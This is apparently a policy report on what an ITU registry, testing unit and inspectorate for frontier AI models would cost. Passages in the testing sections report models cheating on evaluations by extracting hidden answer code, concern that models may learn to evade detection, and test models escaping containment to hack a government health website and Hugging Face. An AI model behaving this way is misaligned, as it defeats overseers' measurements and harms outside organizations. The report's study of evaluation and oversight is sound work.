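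In 2025 the secretariat asked for an increase that would bring in CHF 18.0 million a year. The Council settled on CHF 14.5 million a year, including CHF 500,000 for the radio bureau's software (ITU, 2025). Even this may be optimistic, because the secretariat forecast only CHF 20 million for 2028 and 2029 together, compared with CHF 29.0 million in the 2026–2027 budget.

Governments disagree about who should pay the rest. The United States opposed the proposed method and asked for more work on it (*Comments and proposals on satellite network filings draft methodology*, 2026). The Russian Federation, Armenia and Belarus proposed that satellite operators pay no indirect costs, which would leave those costs to the regular budget (*Improvement of cost recovery mechanism for satellite network filings*, 2026). Argentina suggested a cap of 30% of direct costs. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Malaysia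 and Morocco sought more proportionate and predictable fees (*Enhancing satellite network filing (SNF) cost recovery and addressing processing delays*, 2026).

They also disagree about free filings. Each member state may submit one a year, and governments used 53 in 2025, worth CHF 1.84 million. A government with many filings can choose its most expensive one as the free one, and some developing countries share theirs with multinational companies. The secretariat suggested applying the exemption to each government's cheapest filing, or limiting it to poorer and more vulnerable countries. Based on 2024 filings, the first change would have raised CHF 989,000 and the second CHF 772,000. Some councillors opposed any restriction. The Council sent the matter back to its working group, which is to continue after the Doha conference. Under the secretariat's timetable, councillors would decide on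 new fees in 2027, and the fees would apply from 2028.

A registry of AI models could easily run into the same disputes over who pays. American and Chinese developers would file most of the entries, and other governments would see little reason to subsidize them. Developers would object to paying for the ITU's lawyers and buildings. If every state also had the right to one free entry, a large developer could look for a government that had not used its free entry.

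### The backlog

Under the Radio Regulations, the radio bureau has four months to process a coordination request. In June 2025 it was taking 17 months, and in March 2026 it was still taking 14. Coordination requests are demanding to process, and the ITU reported that it was meeting its deadlines for all other types of filing.

One cause was that the bureau has to process even a filing for some 200,000 satellites, like the one its director cited, whether or not anyone launches them. Another was that the ITU had in effect frozen recruitment, which left several of the bureau's posts empty. The Radio Regulations Board, a group of elected experts, had already noted slow progress in late 2025 and warned that the budget might leave the service short of resources, according to the ITU record of its decisions.

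Delay also costs the ITU money. Under its accounting rules, it can count a fee as revenue only once it has published the filing. At the end of 2025, it had sent invoices for CHF 4.2 million that it could not yet count, and it had not yet invoiced more than 190 coordination requests worth about CHF 3.8 million. An office that depended on fees could therefore fall behind for lack of staff and then lack the income to hire more.

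In May 2026 the ITU Council resolved to allocate CHF 1.0 million from the previous year's savings to the backlog and CHF 1.3 million to filing systems. The first sum was to pay for 2.5 of the three engineers the bureau said it needed in the short term. At CHF 188,000 a year each, the money would last about two years, and new engineers might need up to a year of training. The second sum is less than half the estimated cost of modernizing the software. Money earmarked from fees in 2026 and 2027 would raise it to CHF 2.3 million.

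A 14-month delay would be worse for AI models than for satellites. A satellite operator has seven years from filing to bring a system into use, so a late entry is inconvenient but still describes a current system. By the time the ITU published a 14-month-old entry for Meridian, the company might have replaced the model twice.

### Existing duties to register AI

Two large jurisdictions already require AI developers to file information with the authorities, for different purposes. The European Union's AI Act covers models with "systemic risk", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model is that capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception,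 and the Commission can add models on its own initiative.

The notification only has to show that the model meets the criterion. Developers must also keep technical documentation on matters such as design, training data, computation and testing, and hand it over if the Commission's AI Office asks. The EU's system therefore starts as something close to a deposit registry, but Commission officials can also evaluate any model that worries them and impose fines.

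The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, according to the Commission. That number is a poor guide to how many staff a registry needs, because the office also works on research, innovation and other parts of the Act.

China's rules apply to services rather than to the largest models. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Technical requirements issued in 2024 required providers to assemble at least 2,000 test questions, run a random sample of at least 1,000, and obtain acceptable answers to 90% of them. Officials receive test results as well as a form, but the tests focus on what the answers contain, including politically forbidden content.

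The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that 302 services had completed this filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or almost one every working day in a single country. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, had identified just over 30 models worldwide above the EU's threshold by June 2025. One model can support dozens of services, so a registry of services could have ten times the workload of a registry of models.

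### A costing for the ITU

Epoch AI's count is more than a year old, and the number of models above 10²⁵ operations has certainly grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Growth from 30 models in mid-2025 to the middle of that range would mean about 50 new models a year. The calculation below uses 60 to allow a margin.

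The hours per entry are assumptions. A deposit registry might need ten, mostly for correspondence and publication. The figure for a checked registry is 200 hours, the low end of the estimate for satellite filings. That seems reasonable because Meridian's form would involve less calculation than a satellite constellation's, though more judgment. Verification could take 1,600 hours, or a full year of one person's work. This figure is the least certain because it depends on how inspectors get their evidence.

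With 60 entries, the checked registry would need 12,000 hours a year (60 × 200). At 1,600 hours per post, that makes 7.5 posts, and at the secretariat's average staff cost of CHF 182,000 per post it comes to CHF 1.37 million. The same calculation gives the other results, all in posts and CHF million a year:

| Case | Deposit | Checked | Verified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 new models a year | 0.4 posts (0.07) | 7.5 posts (1.4) | 60 posts (10.9) |
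| 300 new models a year | 1.9 posts (0.3) | 37.5 posts (6.8) | 300 posts (54.6) |
| 60 models, each updated monthly | 1.5 posts (0.3) | 30 posts (5.5) | 240 posts (43.7) |
| 300 models, each updated monthly | 7.5 posts (1.4) | 150 posts (27.3) | 1,200 posts (218.4) |

The second case shows what might happen if states lowered the threshold to 10²⁴ operations, or left it unchanged while training became cheaper. In the third and fourth cases, developers file 12 updates a year for each model, and each update takes a quarter as long as the original entry, which quadruples the work. In the most demanding case, verification would cost more than the ITU's total budget for 2026.

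Even the smallest deposit registry would need two people, so that one could cover for the other, at a cost of CHF 364,000 a year. The figures also leave out software and overheads. If the ITU spent CHF 500,000 a year on the checked registry's systems and added 23.7% for indirect costs, the total for 60 models would be about CHF 2.3 million a year, or 1.4% of the adopted budget for 2026. That is about CHF 38,000 per model a year, a small sum for a company that can train a frontier model.

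Doubling the assumed hours would double the posts to 15, which the ITU could still accommodate if its members paid for them. The rule on updates matters more, and a sensible one would require a new filing only when a developer had trained the model substantially further, changed its safeguards or given it new abilities. Staff would have to decide which changes counted, and developers would have an incentive to describe theirs as minor.

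The satellite service has faced a similar problem. Newer rules require its staff to examine how each satellite in a constellation is deployed, so their workload now depends on the number of satellites as well as filings. The ITU took on this task without a proper estimate of its cost, and in 2026 the Council asked its working group to produce one.

A sudden rise in filings could also leave a checked registry with a backlog. If it had 7.5 posts, enough to examine 60 new models a year, and received 100, it would end the year with 40 unexamined entries, or eight months' work. The ITU could reduce the harm by publishing each declaration on arrival, marked as not yet checked.

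On these numbers, the secretariat could plausibly run a checked registry of the largest models if it had new money and several people who understood AI training and testing, whom it does not appear to have. It could run a deposit registry now, except that it would still need arrangements for storing sensitive information. Verifying every entry would require a different kind of organization.

### Whether an unverified registry is worth having

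A sceptic may argue that a registry of unverified claims is worthless, because an honest developer would publish the information anyway and a dishonest one would lie. This is a strong argument against relying on such a registry to find secret models. A company or government that trained a dangerous model for its own use could leave it unregistered, and nobody searching the entries would learn of it.

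But many uses of a registry do not depend on detecting false entries. If researchers discovered that Meridian could help criminals break into hospital computers, a health ministry in a small country would need to know which version its hospitals were using and whom to call at night, and the developer would usually want to be called. Few governments can keep their own up-to-date list of every large model and its developer, and it makes little sense for 194 governments to each maintain one.

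An entry also puts the company's claims on record. Suppose the developer declares that it tested whether Meridian could help with biological weapons, and an employee later reveals that the company cancelled the tests. The company could not deny having made the claim, because the entry is signed and dated. A national regulator could compare the entry with the employee's documents and punish the company for the false statement if its law allows. A missing entry can also be informative, since anyone could notice that a model on public sale was not in the registry.

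The greater danger is that people would trust the registry too much. A company could advertise Meridian as "registered with the United Nations", and customers might reasonably assume that someone had found it safe. The ITU could mark each field as declared, checked or verified, and states could prohibit companies from presenting registration as approval. Developers would still try to benefit from the association, so ITU staff would have to monitor their advertising as well as review their registration forms.

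## What testing frontier models would require

A registry would record what Meridian's developer had found in its own safety tests. Somebody else would have to test the model to check those findings, and few organizations outside the developers can do that. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the American non-profit METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which by the end of September 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission's AI Office also has the legal power to evaluate models.

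An evaluation goes through roughly the same steps whatever the danger in question, and each step needs different people and equipment:

| Step | People | Computing | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Specialists in the danger, such as biologists or network defenders | Very little | Safe storage for intelligence on threats |
| Building tasks | The same specialists, software engineers | Servers for practice networks | Secrecy for tasks and answers |
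| Measuring human performance | Paid experts who attempt the tasks, a statistician | Ordinary computers | Confidentiality agreements |
| Obtaining access | Lawyers, a security officer | A connection to the model, or chips to run a copy | Protection against theft |
| Running the model | Engineers who can get the best out of it | Most of the computing bill | Isolation from outside networks, monitoring |
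| Checking for cheating | People who can follow the model's code and reasoning | Other models to screen the records | Safe storage for dangerous output |
| Interpreting and reporting | Specialists, a statistician, an editor | Very little | Review of what is safe to publish |

### Choosing the risk and building the tasks

Testers have to pick a specific harm, because no test can show whether Meridian is dangerous in general. They then have to ask who might cause that harm with the model's help and what stops that person today. For cyberattacks on hospitals, they might ask whether Meridian would let a criminal of modest skill break into a network that only a professional could break into now.

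AISI studies cyber attacks, safeguards, models that escape human control and influence over people's views, among other subjects. CAISSI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST is the US standards agency to which the centre belongs.)

An international unit would find it harder than a national one to agree on what to test for. IFP, an American think tank that has costed CAISI's work, expects the US centre to test foreign models for Chinese Communist Party propaganda, while China's own rules require tests for politically forbidden content. Agreement is more likely on testing whether models can help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, because nearly every government fears them.

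Testers must also decide which models to test. In its first year, AISI chose systems that seemed likely to match or surpass the best available, judging partly by the computation used in training. It recognized that this method could miss some of them.

Testers must then turn the risk into tasks they can score. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts selected its 600 questions and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models, having kept the questions from them beforehand. The highest score was about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially harmful, which surprised the researchers. Scale and CAISSI had announced their partnership 20 months earlier, though they may not have spent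 all that time on this benchmark.

Cyber tasks take more engineering. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved away from public hacking puzzles because they were too simple and left out the defenders who would be watching a real network. The institute's engineers therefore built practice networks with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

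Tasks like these can go out of date quickly. In May 2026 two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of the institute's cyber test suites, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Once models pass nearly everything, the suite can no longer be used to tell which is stronger or by how much. IFP assumed in its costing that a finished set of tests could run for many years before needing major updates. That looks optimistic, and an international unit would need task builders permanently.

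### Measuring human performance

A score of 60% means little unless people know how hard the tasks were. METR addresses this by comparing models with skilled humans. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

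The calculation fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β were 1 and the horizon 11 hours, the model would complete 22-hour tasks a third of the time.

The estimate depends on accurate values of t, the time a human takes to complete each task, and these are scarcest for long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Today's strongest models can do many of the short tasks, so the long ones now matter most. If the estimated times for the long tasks were twice the true times, a model would look considerably more capable than it was.

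Timing experts on the other 26 tasks would not be very expensive. If three experts attempted each task, at an average of 12 hours and CHF 150 an hour, the work would take 936 hours and cost CHF 140,400. Finding people with the right skills who are free for two days would be harder, and some of them would give up before finishing, leaving testers with no completion time to record.

### Obtaining access and running the model

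Testers need more than the product that customers use. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final version and a version without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company supplied a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire about its risks as well.

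METR used the model over a remote connection, so the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. This would suit the ITU fairly well, because it would not have to guard a copy that other governments might want to steal. But the developer runs the computers and may be able to see the tasks. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). The ITU could hardly offer anything equivalent, because it has 194 member states and staff from rival countries would have to share the secrets.

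Once the model is connected, engineers give it tools, such as a browser or a programming environment, and must decide how long to let it work. AISI found that modest limits on computing make models look weaker than they are. In its cyber tests, more computing raised success rates for both old and new models, but the newer ones made better use of it. A limit that was fair last year may therefore hide more of what a model can do this year.

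Generous limits cost money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives these examples:

- The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each.
- One frontier model's run through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829.
- On identical tasks, the most expensive way of setting up an agent cost 33 times as much as the cheapest.

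If testers gave Meridian 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and CHF 20 of computing per attempt, they would spend CHF 40,000. At CHF 500 per attempt, which is conceivable if the model works for days, they would spend CHF 1 million. AISI notes that a team can afford fewer attempts as each becomes more expensive. It suggests making further attempts only at tasks whose results are still uncertain, which saves money but requires someone who understands the statistics.

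### Cheating and the meaning of a score

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

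| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and each method has a fault. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. A competent report would therefore give the results under all three methods and explain why they differ.

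METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores. That was a reasonable judgement by experienced people, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company whose model METR was examining.

The problem is not peculiar to METR or to this model. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

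To find cheating, testers have to read records of what the model did. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would produce 2,000 records. At 15 minutes per record, one specialist would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read them all. If a developer handed over Meridian six weeks before release, one person could not finish in time. Other AI models can pick out suspicious records for people to read, but the testers would then have to check how much cheating the screening missed.

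Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR added that a traditional test before release cannot show whether they have, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

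### Containing a model under test

Events in 2026 showed that testers must keep their tests from harming outsiders, as well as guard against theft of the model or the tasks, which used to be their main worry. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of real organizations. Another case came to light in September. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a model that OpenAI was training bypassed its safeguards and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

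If these companies, which employ some of the world's best AI engineers, could not contain their models, a new unit in Geneva should not expect to do so with an ordinary office network. It would need a separate network, with barriers that do not depend on the model obeying instructions. Specialists would have to check the set-up before each test, and someone with authority to stop the test at any hour would have to watch it. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. This is a sensible precaution, but it needs engineers who can fix the mistakes.

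However, isolation makes the tests less realistic. A model with no internet access cannot look up a manual or download a program, so it may fail at something a criminal could do online with its help. The testers would have to copy the useful parts of the internet into the closed network and keep the copies up to date.

The ITU would also face a legal difficulty that a national institute would not, because UN agencies generally have immunity from lawsuits in national courts. If Meridian broke into a hospital's computer systems during an ITU test, the hospital might have nobody to sue, and its government would complain to the Council. Member states would need to agree on compensation, and on who may order dangerous tests, before the first test.

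### Four bodies that test

The four bodies differ greatly in money and powers:

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff | By agreement, including before release | None |
| CAISSI (US) | About $15 million available in fiscal year 2026, six small teams | By agreement, including models with reduced safeguards | None |
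| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025 for all its work | On request under the AI Act | Yes, backed by fines |
| METR | A non-profit that lives on donations | By agreement, under confidentiality terms | None |

AISI's £66 million is about CHF 69 million at an assumed CHF 1.05 to the pound, nearly five times the annual budget of the ITU's standardization sector. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at its current rate. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million as part of the package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Straits Times gave no period for this money, so the annual increase is unclear.

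CAISI is much smaller. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from House members for full funding of NIST's AI work. A two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund adds about $5 million, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. That is about CHF 12 million at an assumed CHF 0.80 to the dollar, slightly less than the ITU spends on standardization in a year.

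The centre may get more funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 at $28.0 million, up from $11.0 million, while IFP puts the request at $27 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. The bill's text would raise funding to $20 million. But at the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* showed that none of the six teams was hiring.

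With this money the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so a small office can do real work. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the documents accompanying recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI discovered and none from the American centre. Secrecy may partly explain this, since the centre does some of its work for security agencies, but AISI also has more than three times the staff.

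Neither government institute can make a developer cooperate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British one as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its access depends on companies' goodwill, which it might lose if it became their regulator.

The EU's AI Office is the exception, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through a remote connection or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. These powers took effect in August 2026, so the office has had little time to use them.

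METR has no power over developers and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on private information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A treaty could give an international unit the right to publish, which technical skill alone cannot provide.

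### What an international unit would cost

The low estimate below is for a unit that tests ten models a year for two risks, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The high one is for 30 models and six risks. Both are for a normal year and exclude the cost of setting up the unit.

| Item, CHF million a year | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staff | 8.0 | 31.4 |
| Outside experts | 0.8 | 3.1 |
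| Computing | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| Security | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| General services | 1.9 | In staff costs |
| **Total** | **12.6** | **49.5** |

The figures rest on these assumptions:

- **Staff.** The low case has 40 people, 35 of them technical, at CHF 200,000 each, slightly more than the ITU pays for its satellite filing staff. The high case has 112 people, 100 of them technical, at CHF 280,000 each. This is IFP's figure of $350,000 for a technical post at CHF 0.80 to the dollar, with overheads included.
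- **Outside experts.** They write some of the tasks and provide the human times. Their fees equal 10% of staff costs, the share that IFP allows for contracts and grants.
- **Computing.** In the low case, each model gets ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, at CHF 20 per attempt. In the high case, each gets 20 attempts at each of 300 tasks, at CHF 50 per attempt.
- **Security.** The low case pays for rented secure rooms, an isolated network and outside checks. The high case pays for a dedicated building and a monitoring team that works day and night. These sums are guesses, and the least certain in the table apart from computing.
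- **General services.** The low case adds 23.7% of staff costs, the rate that the secretariat proposed for satellite filings.

The ITU's standardization sector costs about CHF 14 million a year. A testing unit would cost an estimated 0.9 to 3.5 times as much, or 8% to 31% of the ITU's entire budget for 2026.

If member states paid through their usual contributions, the contributory unit would have to rise by about CHF 35,400 (11%) in the low case and CHF 139,000 (44%) in the high case. The smaller rise is close to the middle option in the proposal that the secretariat abandoned in 2025. But even the high case, at CHF 49.5 million, would cost less than Britain alone spends on AISI, so governments could afford it if they shared the cost and wanted the result.

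IFP's own totals for the American centre are higher, at $26 million a year (about CHF 21 million) for a limited version and $84 million (CHF 67 million) for one able to do everything the government has asked of it. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, and its estimates also cover work on standards, intelligence and industry relations that a testing unit would not have to do.

Computing costs could change the total most. If each attempt cost CHF 200 instead of CHF 50, the high estimate would rise from CHF 49.5 million to CHF 76.5 million. Developers could reduce these costs by letting the unit use their models for free, but a company could then limit how thoroughly the unit tested its model.

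The low estimate also assumes that enough evaluators would accept UN pay. If they did not, the money would go unspent.

### Reviewing results or repeating them

Supporters of a modest role for an international body argue that it need only review other testers' results. National institutes already have the laboratories and the relationships with developers. Repeating their work would occupy scarce specialists, and giving another body access to an unreleased model would create another place from which it could leak or escape.

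The GPT-5.6 Sol case partly supports this view. Reviewers with the full records could have recalculated the time horizon under each treatment of cheating without running the model. But if METR had published only its usual figure, nobody outside could have worked out that another method would put the time horizon above 270 hours.

Records are also limited because they show only what a model did in the testers' attempts, not what it would have done with ten times the computing power or better tools. Given AISI's results on computing limits, a reviewer who reads that Meridian failed should want to retry some of the failed tasks with more computing power. That requires access to the model and someone able to run it.

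Governments also have reasons to distrust one another's institutes. CAISSI's mandate includes representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international standards. China could fairly object to relying on that centre's findings about Chinese models. The centre's independence at home is also in doubt. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said the centre still had no permanent leader. An international reviewer that depended on such a body would have nothing to review if the body stopped publishing.

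The argument for repeating tests is therefore strong, but the ITU would not need to repeat all of them. Auditors check a company's accounts by examining a sample of transactions, and the company has to be careful with every entry because it does not know which ones they will choose. An ITU team could do something similar if it had a right to the full records and to a connection for rerunning a few tasks it chose. Eight people at CHF 200,000 each, with general services at 23.7%, CHF 100,000 for computing and CHF 500,000 for security, would cost about CHF 2.6 million a year, a fifth of the low estimate for a full testing unit.

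The team could begin with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The American centre and AISI have both assessed GLM-5.2, so the ITU could rerun a published test on that model and check whether it got the same result. If eight newly hired evaluators could not reproduce the result, developers would have good reason to refuse them access to newer models.

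## What inspecting developers and data centres would require

Governments would need inspectors to find out whether a developer used the chips it declared, protects its model from theft or is privately running a stronger one, because none of this can be learned from the model's answers in tests.

A declaration can contain false entries or leave something out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a framework for checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI, covers both problems. Inspectors can often expose a false entry by visiting the place it names. To find an omission, they need information from elsewhere, such as a chip maker's sales records, satellite images or an employee's account.

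### Chips and their use

Meridian's developer declared 20,000 chips. Inspectors would ask for a list of serial numbers and compare a random sample with the machines in the data centre. If the company had moved 1,000 of the chips (5%) to a secret site and left empty casings behind, checking 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one empty casing, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. If it had moved 100, the inspectors would have to check about 600 for the same chance. People who know the hardware and can open a server without damaging it could do either check in a few days.

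Inspectors who sample chips from the company's own list cannot find chips missing from it, so they could also check electricity use. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts and 40,000 need 60. A company with 40,000 chips that halved every figure on its registration form would still have the electricity bill for 40,000, unless the extra chips were in another building.

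Establishing what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. The same machines can train a model, run a finished one for customers or do work unrelated to AI, and the framework treats each use as a separate thing to verify. Inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which machines, and someone who has managed a large computing cluster and can spot a gap in the records. Companies would resist this inspection more than a count, because how they use their chips is more sensitive than how many they own.

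### Training records

During training, engineers regularly save the unfinished model as a "checkpoint". The framework would have developers declare the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), its code and data, and intermediate results. An inspector could pick a checkpoint at random, have the company rerun the training from there, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every 2.4 hours, which makes 600 intervals in 60 days. Rerunning six of them would take 288,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the original computation. At an assumed CHF 2 per chip-hour, this one-off check would cost CHF 576,000. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, the inspectors would have a 47% chance of choosing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁶). To raise that to 95%, they would have to rerun 29 intervals, which would cost about CHF 2.8 million.

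Repeating a training run exactly as declared can give slightly different results, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. The inspector therefore needs experience of training large models to judge how large a difference can occur without a false declaration. Even a perfect match would confirm only the declared run, and the developer could have carried out others without declaring them.

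### Security and internal deployment

The developer might declare that only 40 employees can copy Meridian's weights. Inspectors would check this against the access system's list and look for contractors or automated accounts with the same rights. They might also ask an employee to copy out a harmless file of the same size, to test whether an alarm goes off. Security auditors do similar work for banks, so an international body could hire people with that experience.

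Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the model is later released. Customers don't see this use, so inspectors would have to rely on the company's logs and employees. The inspectors would need to know which models are running, what each can do without a person's approval and who can shut it down.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in one of the July 2026 escapes, OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another non-profit. For such cases, METR proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. All three are inspection methods, but whoever reads the transcripts also needs a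 tester's knowledge of how models behave.

### Proposals for international verification

Researchers who write about AI treaties usually use the term "verification", which is broader than inspection. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board uses the term to include checking what a model can do and whether it was tested properly.

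Secrecy makes verification difficult, because an engineer who reads Meridian's training code to check a declaration also learns how to train Meridian. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, says the ideal scheme would show each side that the other is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Those assumptions are sensible, since a scheme that works only among friendly governments would be of little use to the United States and China.

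The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has the more drastic aim of halting the development of superhuman AI. It considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds such AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Inspectors would enforce that halt, whereas the ITU's would check the declarations of companies that were free to continue.

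Many of the techniques would be the same, however. An earlier report by the team considers how to track AI chips, confirm that nobody is using them for large training runs and certify evaluations of models. A second *Summary* (2026) from MIRI describes a low-technology way to track chips, in which international inspectors count them, look for tampering, audit security and install cameras. The 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes reducing the work by first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, such as a personal computer. It treats large training runs as a proxy for dangerous development, because researchers do not understand the dangers of AI well enough to write a rule against such development directly.

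The proposals depend heavily on equipment that is not ready. The 2025 framework has six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistle-blower programmes. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Scher (2024) acknowledges in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal techniques are not yet feasible, but argues that greater access, including physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. That makes inspection possible sooner, but also more intrusive and more labour-intensive.

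Some verification methods need no cooperation from the state under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides ten methods into those that need little or no access, those that need the state's permission, and those that need special rules for hardware. Satellite images, which are in the first group, could reveal a large undeclared data centre but not what was running inside.

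The choice of inspector is less settled than the choice of method. The MIRI team's 2025 edition largely omits institutional details. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and governance above a threshold of computing power. The 2025 framework cites two precedents from nuclear arms control: inspections by an international agency on behalf of many states, and the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out directly on each other. If the United States and China chose to inspect each other directly for AI, an ITU inspectorate would have no role in the two countries that matter most for AI.

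### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects commercial chemical plants that could be misused.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, 2026 | EUR 442.1 million, proposed | EUR 82.9 million, adopted |
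| Of which verification | EUR 171.4 million, proposed | EUR 33.2 million, adopted |
| Inspections | Nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 | 210 industry inspections approved for 2026 |
| Laboratories | Its own and a network of others | Its own and designated national ones |

In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA secretariat asked member states for a verification budget of CHF 159 million for 2026, almost exactly the ITU's whole budget for that year. The OPCW's verification budget, which its members adopted in November 2025, is CHF 31 million, or 19% of the ITU's budget (OPCW, 2025). Both conversions assume a rate of CHF 0.93 to the euro.

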